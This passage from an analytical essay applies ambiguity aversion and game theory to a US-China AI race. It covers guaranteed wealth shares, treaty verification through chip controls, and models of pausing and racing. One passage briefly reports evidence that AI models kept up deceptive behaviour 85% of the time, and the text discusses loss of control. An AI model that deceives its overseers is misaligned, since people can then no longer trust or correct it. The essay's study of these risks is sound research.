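Unreliable estimates leave the actor facing ambiguity, which supports the second premise, that no single prior is warranted. But this isn't enough to make the case for the share, because the third premise requires an unfavourable prior that the actor has reason to take seriously, and a bad estimate doesn't provide one.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates evidence from ignorance using a hypothetical six-sided die. Only three sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank. From this evidence, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief, and at most 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. The difference between the two comes entirely from the three unseen sides.

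The same method applies to a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of none. If an analyst thinks the forecaster is only 30% reliable, Lohn multiplies both figures by 0.3, which gives 6% evidence for catastrophe and 24% against it, and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance. Belief falls from 20% to 6%, but Plausibility rises from 20% to 76%.

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially when sources conflict. With only one source, though, an actor might well treat them as limits and use a range for q of 6% to 76%. Suppose the actor is sure that w is 60%. If it trusted the forecaster completely, it would value racing at 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51, and turn down a share worth 0.45. After discounting the forecast, it values racing at 0.24 × 0.64, or about 0.15, and would accept a deal worse than the status quo.

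The forecast itself has little effect on the Plausibility. A forecast of 1% instead of 20%, discounted in the same way, would still have given a Plausibility of about 70%. Almost all of the increase comes from distrust of the forecaster, so an actor could make the danger look as large as it liked by trusting its advisers less. This is the most serious weakness in any attempt to derive the prior set from the unreliability of forecasts.

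The actor needs some positive reason to think a high value of q might be right before taking it seriously. Experiments can provide limited help. Lohn mentions evidence that AI models maintained deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but experts still don't know when a model would start deceiving people or how society would respond. Arguments about how control might fail can also help, and the disagreement over q seems to be partly about how much weight these arguments deserve. In a study Lohn describes, a group worried about extinction gave it a 25% chance, 250 times the sceptics' figure. The worried group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

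By this standard, 30% seems a defensible upper limit for q. Some informed people give estimates that high or higher, and they can explain how a race would lead to disaster. The 76% from discounting a single forecast has no such support. The 30% limit is still a judgement, and someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments could reasonably choose 10%.

### Conquest compared with extinction

Unlike extinction, conquest is something a population can survive, and it might even prosper if the victor had advanced AI and shared its benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if extinction is much worse than a rival's dominance, the case against racing is stronger than it is under their own payoffs.

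States may not see much difference between conquest and catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it expects a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares only about its own survival treats loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, so it builds the system and accepts a 10% chance of human extinction. If the whole 20% were a chance of Chinese dominance, a government that thought dominance less than half as bad as extinction would not build it. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity by setting fire to the atmosphere with the first atomic test.

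The running example is closer to the self-interested state's view, since it values conquest only slightly above catastrophe. Assigning conquest a higher value widens this gap and makes racing more attractive, because losing matters less. With conquest at 0.4, for instance, the lower value of racing rises from 0.322 to 0.448, almost as high as a share worth 0.45. Assigning catastrophe a lower value also widens the gap, but makes racing less attractive.

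The second change can quickly make the maxmin rule unnecessary. The table shows how low the utility of catastrophe must be for a share worth 0.45 to beat the race under every prior in the set, assuming w is at most 70% and the other utilities are unchanged.

| Lowest q in the set | Utility of catastrophe must be below |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | −4.9 |
| 1% | −27 |
| 0.1% | −279 |
| One in a million | About −280,000 |

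Some people think extinction is worse than any of these figures imply, because it would prevent all future lives. If its disutility is unlimited, any positive chance of catastrophe gives the race an expected utility of minus infinity, whether q is 30% or one in a trillion. The width of the prior set then matters only if the set includes a prior under which catastrophe is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

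The argument from unlimited disutility is therefore different from the maxmin argument, and it conflicts with the continuity axiom behind the maxmin rule. If an agreement left even a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, its expected utility would also be minus infinity, so expected utility could not rank the two options. The actor could break the tie by choosing whichever option made catastrophe less likely, but it would then have to give up the whole share and accept conquest if doing so reduced that chance at all.

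## How large and how secure the share must be

A guaranteed share worth 0.45 could be nearly a third of all the wealth that AI makes possible or about half of 1% of it, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to the actor. Security also matters, because a share that depends on an agreement that might collapse is not a constant act.

### Why growth makes half nearly as good as nine tenths

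In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler starts with two actors dividing a fixed total of one unit, so whatever one gains, the other loses. If each holds 0.5 units and the total grows to 1.5, both can gain. But either would get far more by taking 90% than by taking half, and would leave its rival with 0.15 units, less than the rival had at the start. If the total grows to 1,000 instead, even a tenth is 100 units, so both actors could end up much richer than before.

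On a logarithmic scale, an actor's gain is the logarithm of its new holdings divided by its old ones. The table uses natural logarithms.

| New total | Gain from half | Gain from nine tenths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 units | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 units | 6.91 | 7.50 |

Suppose an actor with 0.5 units of resources and logarithmic utility can either accept half the total peacefully or fight for 90%, keeping only its original 0.5 units if it loses. Getting 90% instead of half would more than double its utility gain if the total is 1.5 units, but would add only about 9% if the total is 1,000. To prefer fighting, the actor would need a chance of success above about 41% with the smaller total and 92% with the larger one.

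The difference between half and nine tenths is worth the same however much wealth grows. Nine tenths is always 1.8 times as much as half, so the difference is 0.59 in both rows. But with more growth, the actor has more to lose by fighting. If the loser of a fight still received a tenth of the new total, the actor would need a 73% chance of success in both cases, and abundance would make no difference. Drexler's argument therefore works only if losing means missing out on most of the new wealth. The running example meets this condition, because being conquered is worth 0.1 to the actor however rich the victor becomes.

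In a 2018 talk that presented an early version of the argument, Drexler claimed that, given the risk of conflict, an actor can expect to lose by trying to take everything. He gave no odds for the conflict, and an actor almost sure of winning could still do better by fighting.

Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility is a poor guide across such a wide range of wealth. Most people living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling their income than about whether a windfall brought them $100 million or $200 million a year. This strengthens the case for sharing, because it suggests that the value of additional wealth falls even faster than a logarithm implies.

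It also means the value of a larger share depends on how rich the actor is when it makes the comparison. An actor that already had 500 units might want 900 instead of 500 as much as it now wants 0.9 instead of 0.5. Drexler's argument therefore assumes a single decision about the whole expansion, a condition Drexler restates in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. If growth came as ten doublings with a new decision at each, an actor that held half would gain 85% more by taking 90% of the new total than by taking half again, and this would be true at every doubling. An agreement made in advance would have to hold after the parties had become rich and the reason for signing it had weakened.

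### The smallest acceptable share

Suppose the actor in the running example now holds 0.5 units and the future total is 1,000. Its utility is 0.2 at its present holdings and 1 if it owns everything. With logarithmic utility, a share of x units is worth

0.2 + 0.8 × ln(x/0.5) / ln(1,000/0.5).

With linear utility, where every unit adds the same amount, it is worth

0.2 + 0.8 × (x − 0.5) / (1,000 − 0.5).

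The smallest acceptable share is the one worth as much as the race. The table gives it as a percentage of the total.

| How the actor values the race | Smallest share, logarithmic utility | Smallest share, linear utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the worst prior, as under maxmin (0.322) | 0.16% | 15% |
| By the middle prior (0.491) | 0.8% | 36% |
| By the most favourable prior (0.694) | 5.4% | 62% |

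A maxmin actor with logarithmic utility would settle for about 1.6 units, roughly three times what it has now, even if its rival took the other 998. If the value of extra wealth fell faster as wealth grew, the actor would accept less. For example, if utility fell short of a ceiling by an amount inversely proportional to wealth, the maxmin actor would accept 0.06% of the total and the middle-prior actor 0.08%.

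Under logarithmic utility, half of the total is worth about 0.93, well above 0.694, so it is better than the race under every prior in the set, as is any share above 5.4%. Aversion to ambiguity adds nothing to the case for these shares, and in general the actor needs the maxmin rule less when the argument from abundance is stronger. The maxmin actor and the middle-prior actor disagree only about shares between 0.16% and 0.8%, which are much smaller than either side in a close race would be likely to propose.

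With linear utility, half of the total is worth only 0.60. An actor using the middle prior would accept half, but one using the most favourable prior would race. Both would refuse a third of the total, which a maxmin actor would accept.

These percentages depend on the utilities assigned to the race's outcomes, and the utility of 0 for catastrophe fits the logarithmic scale badly. On that scale, it corresponds to keeping about 15% of present holdings, which is too much to count as ruin. A lower utility for catastrophe would make the race less attractive and further reduce the smallest acceptable share.

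### Insurance while the winner is unknown

Bostrom and colleagues suggest an insurance-like scheme in which the winner would pay some of the proceeds to the rest. The scheme depends on ignorance about who will win. They borrow the "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their place in it.

Actors can protect themselves to some extent by spreading their investments, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Advanced AI might concentrate wealth and reshuffle it, making an actor's present rank a poor predictor of its future rank. Investors can't buy stakes in secret start-ups, and a country that depends on one industry can't quickly change to another. By the time a new kind of asset is clearly rising in value, much of the increase may already have happened.

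The insurance could be cheap in a rich enough world. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. At extreme levels of wealth, they argue, it might matter little whether a rich state gave away 0.1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gave something. They therefore emphasise a guaranteed minimum well above zero.

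Insurance can compensate an actor for losing to a rival, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay the claim. To protect the actor against catastrophe, the agreement must also make AI development safer.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a numerical example of an agreement between the United States and China. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. Without an agreement, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other is left with 1. With even odds and logarithmic utility, each side would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, or 1% of the total. An even split would give each side 5,000. Both would prefer that split to the gamble unless one of them had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

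In this example both sides know the odds, so they face risk rather than ambiguity. Under ambiguity they would accept even less. If each side thought its chance of winning could be as low as 40% and followed the maxmin rule, it would accept about 40 units.

An actor's smallest acceptable share is a poor guide to what it should ask for. If two sides would each accept 100 units out of 10,000, they still have 9,800 to bargain over. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for equal shares of national wealth, but most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

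The surplus to bargain over shrinks, on average, as the sides learn more about who is likely to win. If new information raised one side's chance from 50% to 90%, the surplus would fall from 9,800 units to about 6,000. At 99%, it would be under 900. Forethought concludes that both sides should prefer to sign early. The leader has some reason to wait for better terms, but the side that is behind can offer the leader a larger share to sign now.

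The proof of this result assumes that both sides agree on the odds and that one of them is certain to dominate. If both were overconfident, there might be no deal. For example, two governments that each gave themselves a 95% chance of winning would together demand about 12,600 units, more than the total.

### Actors that want rank or power

More wealth cannot give two rivals what they want if each wants to be richer than the other. Drexler accepts that positional goods like this limit the argument from abundance, but thinks vast growth would still help because everyone could live well despite large inequalities. In the 2018 talk's example, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the global poor have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy those who are already richest, but not a country that wants to overtake its rival.

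Other desires may be hard to satisfy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Such a person could have linear utility even at enormous wealth. The essay also estimates that billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their fortunes could produce. This is weak evidence that very rich people keep finding other uses for their money, though some may keep it mainly to control their companies.

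Suppose an actor cares only about its rank, measured by its share of the total wealth. An even split leaves its rank unchanged, so however much wealth there is, the split is worth 0.2, the same as the status quo. Even a maxmin actor would then race. If utility rose in a straight line from 0.2 for half the wealth to 1 for all of it, the actor would need at least about 58% to accept a deal. Two such rivals could not agree on any division, because each would need more than half.

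Most governments presumably care about both wealth and rank. Suppose a government values an even split at 0.93 for wealth and 0.2 for rank, and takes a weighted average of the two. The table shows how its choice changes as it gives more weight to rank.

| Weight on rank | Choice between an even split and the race |
| --- | --- |
| Below 32% | The split is better under every prior |
| 32% to 60% | Maxmin and middle-prior actors take the split, but an actor with the most favourable prior races |
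| 60% to 83% | Only the maxmin actor takes the split |
| Above 83% | Even the maxmin actor races |

Ambiguity aversion can therefore matter for an even split if the actor cares enough about rank. The table leaves the value of conquest at 0.1, but an actor that cared about rank might value it lower, which would favour the split.

A desire for power over others is harder to satisfy, and Drexler doesn't solve this problem. No agreement can give both sides power over each other, though one could protect each side from domination by the other. A government that wants dominance for its own sake would accept such an agreement only if it valued wealth or safety enough to give up dominance.

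### If the agreement might fail

So far the share has been certain. Suppose instead that the agreement has a chance d of failing and leaving the actor conquered. A share worth 0.45 if it arrives is then worth

(1 − d) × 0.45 + d × 0.1 = 0.45 − 0.35d.

This is higher than the race's lower value of 0.322 as long as d is below about 37%. Since the actor uses the worst prior, this limit applies to the highest d it takes seriously.

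If the only danger is a catastrophe under the agreement, with a chance c, the share is worth (1 − c) × 0.45, and c must be below about 28%. This is lower than the 37% limit for conquest alone because catastrophe is worse than conquest. If both dangers are present and c could be as high as 10%, the highest tolerable chance of conquest, given that no catastrophe occurs, falls from 37% to about 26%.

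Somebody has to build advanced AI before there is any AI-enabled wealth to share, so some chance of catastrophe is hard to avoid. If development under the agreement could be as dangerous as the race, with up to a 30% chance of catastrophe, the share's worst-case value would fall from 0.45 to 0.315 and the maxmin actor should race. For a share worth 0.45 to be enough, the agreement must therefore also reduce the danger at least a little.

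The agreement could also hold without making anyone rich, perhaps because safety work took much longer than expected. If the actor then stayed at the status quo, worth 0.2, the share would still be better than the race as long as the chance of that outcome was below about 51%.

Once the share is uncertain, ambiguity counts against both options. The actor has to compare the lowest expected value of the share with that of the race, and the two can come from different priors.

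For example, an actor might think that d is between 5% and 50%. At the midpoint of this range, the share is worth about 0.35. But the maxmin rule uses 50%, which reduces the share's value to 0.275, so the actor should race. This is a serious difficulty for the argument, because a government that can't estimate the odds of a race may be no better at estimating the odds that an unprecedented treaty will last. The maxmin rule favours the agreement only if the actor can rule out a high chance of failure.

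A larger share can make up for less security. The table treats each danger separately.

| Utility of the share if it arrives | Highest tolerable chance of conquest | Highest tolerable chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 11% | 8% |
| 0.45 | 37% | 28% |
| 0.60 (half of the total, linear utility) | 56% | 46% |
| 0.93 (half of the total, logarithmic utility) | 73% | 65% |

Abundance helps even when an agreement is insecure. Forethought notes that parties can accept some chance of a deal failing if it is attractive enough.

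### What could make the share secure

Verification, or checking whether the other parties are keeping their promises, can help even if it doesn't prevent cheating. If the actor discovers a breach early enough to restart its own AI programme, it enters a late race instead of being conquered immediately. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in that race could be as high as 30%, and the actor's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe could be as low as 20%. The late race would be worth at least 0.196, nearly twice as much as being conquered. With a share worth 0.45, the actor could then tolerate a chance of failure of up to 50%, compared with 37% if failure meant immediate conquest.

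Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, all of which rely on controlling the chips used to build advanced systems. They think monitoring declared data centres is technically workable, since inspectors could cut the power if other checks failed. Tracking new chips also looks feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

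The weak point is finding existing chips that a party has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, located facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find more. But if dangerous systems come to need fewer chips, cheating will be easier to hide.

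Some forms of verification are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as deployable, though they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal tools were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that most of the specific technical problems in building better tools had received little or no work by early 2025.

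Even perfect verification would not guarantee a share. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that the checks it proposes detect violations but leave enforcement to others. Chip inspections could show that nobody was secretly racing, but they could not force the winner to share any wealth.

Drexler proposes defensive weapons as the source of security. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that abundance addresses the motive for conflict but not the problem of security. *Coercive Cooperation* draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states are safest when defence has the advantage over attack and each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects advanced AI to make both conditions achievable by designing defensive systems, helping to build them in enormous numbers, and letting rivals verify what those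 systems can do.

These systems do not exist, and they depend on the same technology that the parties would be racing to build. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* suggests that governments could keep competing for now and change course late, once the dangers were obvious and AI could help build the defences. But Drexler admits that the contingency plans for this are not yet in place.

The other possibility is an agreement that binds the parties before anyone knows who is ahead. The main difficulty is that a state confident of gaining a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from sanctions or a damaged reputation. Forethought considers several ways around this:

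- The parties could grow in step, so that neither was ever strong enough to win by a single betrayal and each could punish small violations.
- Each could install AI systems designed to enforce the terms even against its own government.
- They could jointly build an independent force to police the agreement, or merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did.
- They could limit the agreement to about 20 years and then renegotiate.

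An agreement to grow in step would resemble past nuclear arms control, but it would fail if one side could secretly build the technology needed to break away. AI enforcers raise a similar problem, because each side would have to confirm what the other's system would do. A time limit would make signing less frightening, but the parties might race for a stronger bargaining position as the agreement neared its end. Forethought is unsure whether such an agreement is possible, though more hopeful than not.

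Diplomacy is still far from this point. The new dialogue on superintelligence is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how their understanding on human involvement in military decisions will work.

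Forethought's reasoning favours an early agreement, while Drexler's favours a late change of course. An early agreement would have to rely on untested enforcement, and a late one might come after one side is too far ahead to need it. With today's tools, an actor would struggle to rule out a 40% chance that an agreement would fail and leave it conquered. A maxmin actor should probably refuse a share worth 0.45 at that risk. It could still accept an equal split worth 0.93, which would be better than racing even if the chance of failure were 70%.

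## When the rival may race anyway

A guaranteed share exists only if the rival also agrees to it, though so far we have treated it as an option the actor can pick alone. On its own, an actor can offer a settlement, accept one, or hold back and hope the rival doesn't race. These choices fare very differently under the maxmin rule.

### Settling together and holding back alone

In a joint settlement, both sides stop racing and divide the proceeds, whereas in unilateral restraint only the actor stops. Suppose the rival then wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 30%. Restraint then has a worst-case expected value of 0.70 × 0.1, or 0.07, compared with 0.322 for racing. Even if the actor's restraint removed all danger of catastrophe, it would be worth only 0.1, the value of being conquered. An actor following the maxmin rule, who would choose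 a share worth 0.45 over racing, would therefore still race rather than hold back alone. So would an expected-utility actor with any prior in the set.

The actor might hold back first, hoping that the rival will follow and both will get the share. Under the maxmin rule, this beats racing only if the actor's lowest plausible estimate of the chance that the rival will follow is at least 66%.

A conditional offer requires much less trust, because the actor keeps racing until the rival signs. Suppose negotiating takes time, so that a refusal leaves the actor with a lowest chance of victory without a catastrophe of 38% instead of 40%. Making the offer is still better than racing without one if the chance of acceptance is at least 9%.

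Most of the public debate is about joint settlements. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. In a prisoner's dilemma, whatever one side does, the other does better by racing, though both would be better off if neither raced. Anthropic said in June that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was ahead, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026).

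Holding back alone can still make sense if catastrophe is much worse than conquest and restraint makes catastrophe less likely. For example, if restraint cut the highest chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%, a maxmin actor would hold back alone if the utility of catastrophe were below about −2.4. Formal models of the race differ mainly on how much one side's restraint reduces the danger.

### When a pause is in both states' interest

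Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing and pausing temporarily to make AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win. They set the chance of catastrophe at 15%, a figure based on expert surveys, if the winner raced, and at zero if the winner paused.

Four quantities determine what the states should do. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning safely, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C measures how bad a catastrophic loss of control is relative to the benefit of a safe win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and catastrophe −C. Technological uncertainty, σ, makes the result depend less on which state is ahead or moving faster.

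Let R be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ measure the extra speed gained by racing. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × R − 1.

If the rival races, the state should pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × R − 1.

With W at 1, σ at 0.1 and evenly matched states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, so catastrophe must be far worse before a state should pause alone. Roussel and colleagues identify four strategic situations, which the table illustrates with the same W and σ.

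| Situation | Stable outcome | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | Evenly matched, C = 1 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Evenly matched, C = 2 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Evenly matched, C = 10 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | Leader has a 90% chance if both choose alike, C = 2 |

An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice. In the Subversion example, the weaker state races while the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%.

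The Trust situation shows what can go wrong without a binding agreement. The next table gives a state's expected payoffs in that example.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.125 |

Both states would prefer to pause together. But if a maxmin actor can't rule out either choice by its rival, its worst-case payoff is −0.06 from pausing and 0.125 from racing, so it races. It would pause only if every probability it took seriously for the rival pausing was at least 79%. The same caution that makes a secure share attractive therefore makes pausing look dangerous when the rival might still race.

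The running example is in the Preemption situation. Its value for conquest is a tenth of the way from catastrophe to victory, so C is only about 0.11. Evenly matched states would keep a mutual pause only if conquest were worth at least 0.61 on the running example's scale.

A mutual pause differs from a guaranteed share because it leaves both states competing for the whole prize. But a share agreement must also deter cheating. If the actor raced while its rival kept the agreement, Roussel and colleagues' formulas would give it an 82% chance of winning. With the running example's utilities, cheating would be worth about 0.71. A share worth 0.45 would not deter cheating unless the agreement also made it risky or penalized it. Half of the total, worth 0.93 on the logarithmic scale, would be enough without such measures.

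Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, pointing to expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes. This is indirect evidence about C, since a government can fund safety research and still think losing the race would be worse. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, they say their model doesn't predict a pause, and that problems of trust and verification might prevent one even if it was in both states' interests.

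### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow the race

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers a race that is already under way, in which each side must decide whether to deploy advanced AI first. Let V be the value of the technology, S the share of it that the follower receives, π the chance that the AI is aligned, D the cost of catastrophe to each side, and I the leader's investment. The payoffs are

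leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because misaligned AI would harm the follower as much as the leader. When a side compares leading with following, the two terms cancel, and the advantage of going first is

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 80%, and the winner takes everything. If D is 500, the leader expects −30 and the follower −100, so each side would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If D is 5,000, the payoffs fall to −930 and −1,000, but leading is still better by 70. Tan calls the conditions where both sides have reason to deploy first despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as catastrophe becomes worse.

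A larger catastrophe can even make a side more eager to deploy. If a developer thinks its own system has an 85% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75% chance, a D of 500 adds 50 to the advantage of going first. Both developers could reason this way, each believing its own system is safer.

Sharing the prize works better than the fear of disaster in this model. With an equal split, S is 50%, the term containing V disappears, and going first only costs money. In the example above, neither side has reason to go first once the follower's share exceeds about 44%. To match what would be best for both sides together at every value of V, the share must be at least

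S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is about 48% in the example and approaches half as D grows.

These shares are fairly large, but Tan assumes that every unit of wealth has the same value. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, with a total of 1,000 units, a tenth is worth about 0.76 and the other nine tenths about 0.99. Guaranteeing the loser a tenth would therefore cut the gap between winning and losing from 0.9 to about 0.23. A fairly small share could remove most, but not all, of the incentive to race.

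Tan also expects monitoring to work better alongside a shared prize. If monitoring shows that the rival is years behind, the leader can take time for safety work. But a rival that sees the leader is about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. It would have less reason to do so if losing still brought a reasonable share.

### Why the two models disagree about catastrophe

Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is rational if the catastrophe would be bad enough, while Tan finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy first. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves.

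In Tan's model, if the actor doesn't deploy, the rival will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of misalignment, so restraint doesn't reduce the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. With evenly matched states and σ at 0.1, a state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning, which lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12.3%. A large enough C can make that reduction of 2.7 percentage points worthwhile. If both states pause, the danger disappears.

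Tan has a similar disagreement with a RAND Corporation model and attributes it to timing. The RAND researchers study states that have not started racing and can still choose to cooperate, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Agreeing to stop before a race begins can remove most of the danger, but one side's restraint near the end of the race might only change whose system causes the disaster.

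Neither assumption is realistic in every case. A careful developer that stayed close to the lead might still influence safety standards or finish first, but Tan's model excludes these possibilities. Roussel and colleagues end the race when one state succeeds, but acknowledge that the loser might continue and build its own dangerous system. In that case, winning safely would not remove the danger, and a lone pause would accomplish less than their figures suggest.

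### Racing and pacing over time

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms adjust their speed continuously instead of choosing it once. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β.

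A firm is racing if it always goes at top speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance together at the speed of safety progress. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up. The leader may wait for it, or may race on if safety is too far behind for waiting to be worthwhile.

The firms' behavior depends on the effective disaster rate, the constant rate that would make an endless race starting at the threshold equally valuable.

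- If the rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- If the rate is between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the rate is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use a rate of 0.9 to show how much the rival's response matters in the middle case. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from racing immediately. But if two level firms both pace permanently, they get 0.40 each, clearly more than the 0.3448 they would each get if both raced.

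Firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks the pattern. The threat works only if both can see what the other is doing. In a version with hidden capabilities, a new model stays hidden until the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can build a lead during that delay and keep it even if its rival then starts racing.

With the figures above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, the delay can be at most about 0.61 units of time before a firm gains by cheating. That is roughly how long a racing firm would take to multiply its profits by two and a half while its rival paced. Below the lower boundary, pacing fails however short the delay, while above the upper boundary it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay by revealing progress before deployment.

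These firms care only about profits, and neither pays the other anything, so the model doesn't directly cover a guaranteed share. It does show that self-interested rivals might be able to restrain each other without a treaty if they can observe each other and the danger is great enough.

### What a set of priors would change

All three models use expected utility with known probabilities. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty, but it is risk rather than ambiguity, because each value of σ gives exact odds of winning. Tan appeals to uncertainty without known odds when discussing policy, for example as a reason to set the follower's share above S*, but the payoffs in Tan's model use exact probabilities of alignment.

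Replacing known odds with a set of priors doesn't change the choice of an actor that would race under every prior in the set. If the chance of alignment in Tan's example could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, the advantage of going first would be between 20 and 85, so even a maxmin actor would rather lead than follow. Restraint alone fails in the running example for the same reason.

A prior set can matter when the better choice depends on the odds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model is between 5% and 30% instead of exactly 15%, and the odds of winning stay the same. For evenly matched states, the value of C at which a maxmin actor should pause falls from 1.6 to about 0.3 if the rival also pauses, and from 8.9 to about 3.1 if the rival does not. An actor sure that the chance was 30% would have the same thresholds.

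Ambiguity could help sustain pacing in a similar way. Suppose a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example thinks the disaster rate is constant above the threshold but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Pacing along the threshold carries no risk of disaster, so it is worth 0.40 whatever the rate. An endless race is worth about 0.417 at the midpoint rate of 0.4 but only about 0.370 at the highest rate, so a maxmin firm would keep pacing if its rival did.

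These calculations treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a real rival would also reason about the actor. A full theory would have to describe how two cautious actors respond to each other. Nehama, for example, studies games in which players know nothing about each other's preferences and use a worst-case rule. In the race, an actor that fears the worst about its rival may race in self-defence, which gives the rival a reason to do the same.

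### How pessimism can make a deal easier

Scholars of international relations now generally see war as a failure of bargaining, according to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025). War is costly, so there should be some agreement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two sides have $100 to divide. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole amount, with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

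If side A would win a war against side B with probability p, and fighting would cost them c₁ and c₂ respectively as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Risk aversion widens this range, while optimism about winning narrows it and can eliminate it. For example, if the prize is $100, fighting costs each side $20, and both are sure they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

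Pessimism should have the opposite effect, though Fearon doesn't work out that case. If each side thinks its chance of winning could be as low as 40% and uses the maxmin rule, each values fighting at $20, so the range of acceptable deals widens from $40 to $60.

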